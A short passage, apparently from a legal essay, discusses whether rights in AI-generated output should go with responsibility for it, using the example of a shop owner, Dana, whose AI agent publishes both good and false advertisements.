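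Linking rights and responsibilities still has some merit. Mukherjee and Chang reject a new property right in AI output partly because it would separate the two, leaving it unclear who had a duty to warn people about a dangerous product or recall it. Dana should not be able to register the agent's best advertisements as her own work and then describe its false ones as the independent acts of a machine. Courts can prevent that without a single rule for both rights and responsibilities, by treating her claim to the advertisements as evidence that she had adopted what the agent published for her shop. But responsibility need not bring rights with it. Dana might have to pay for the false post without gaining any right to stop other people from copying it.
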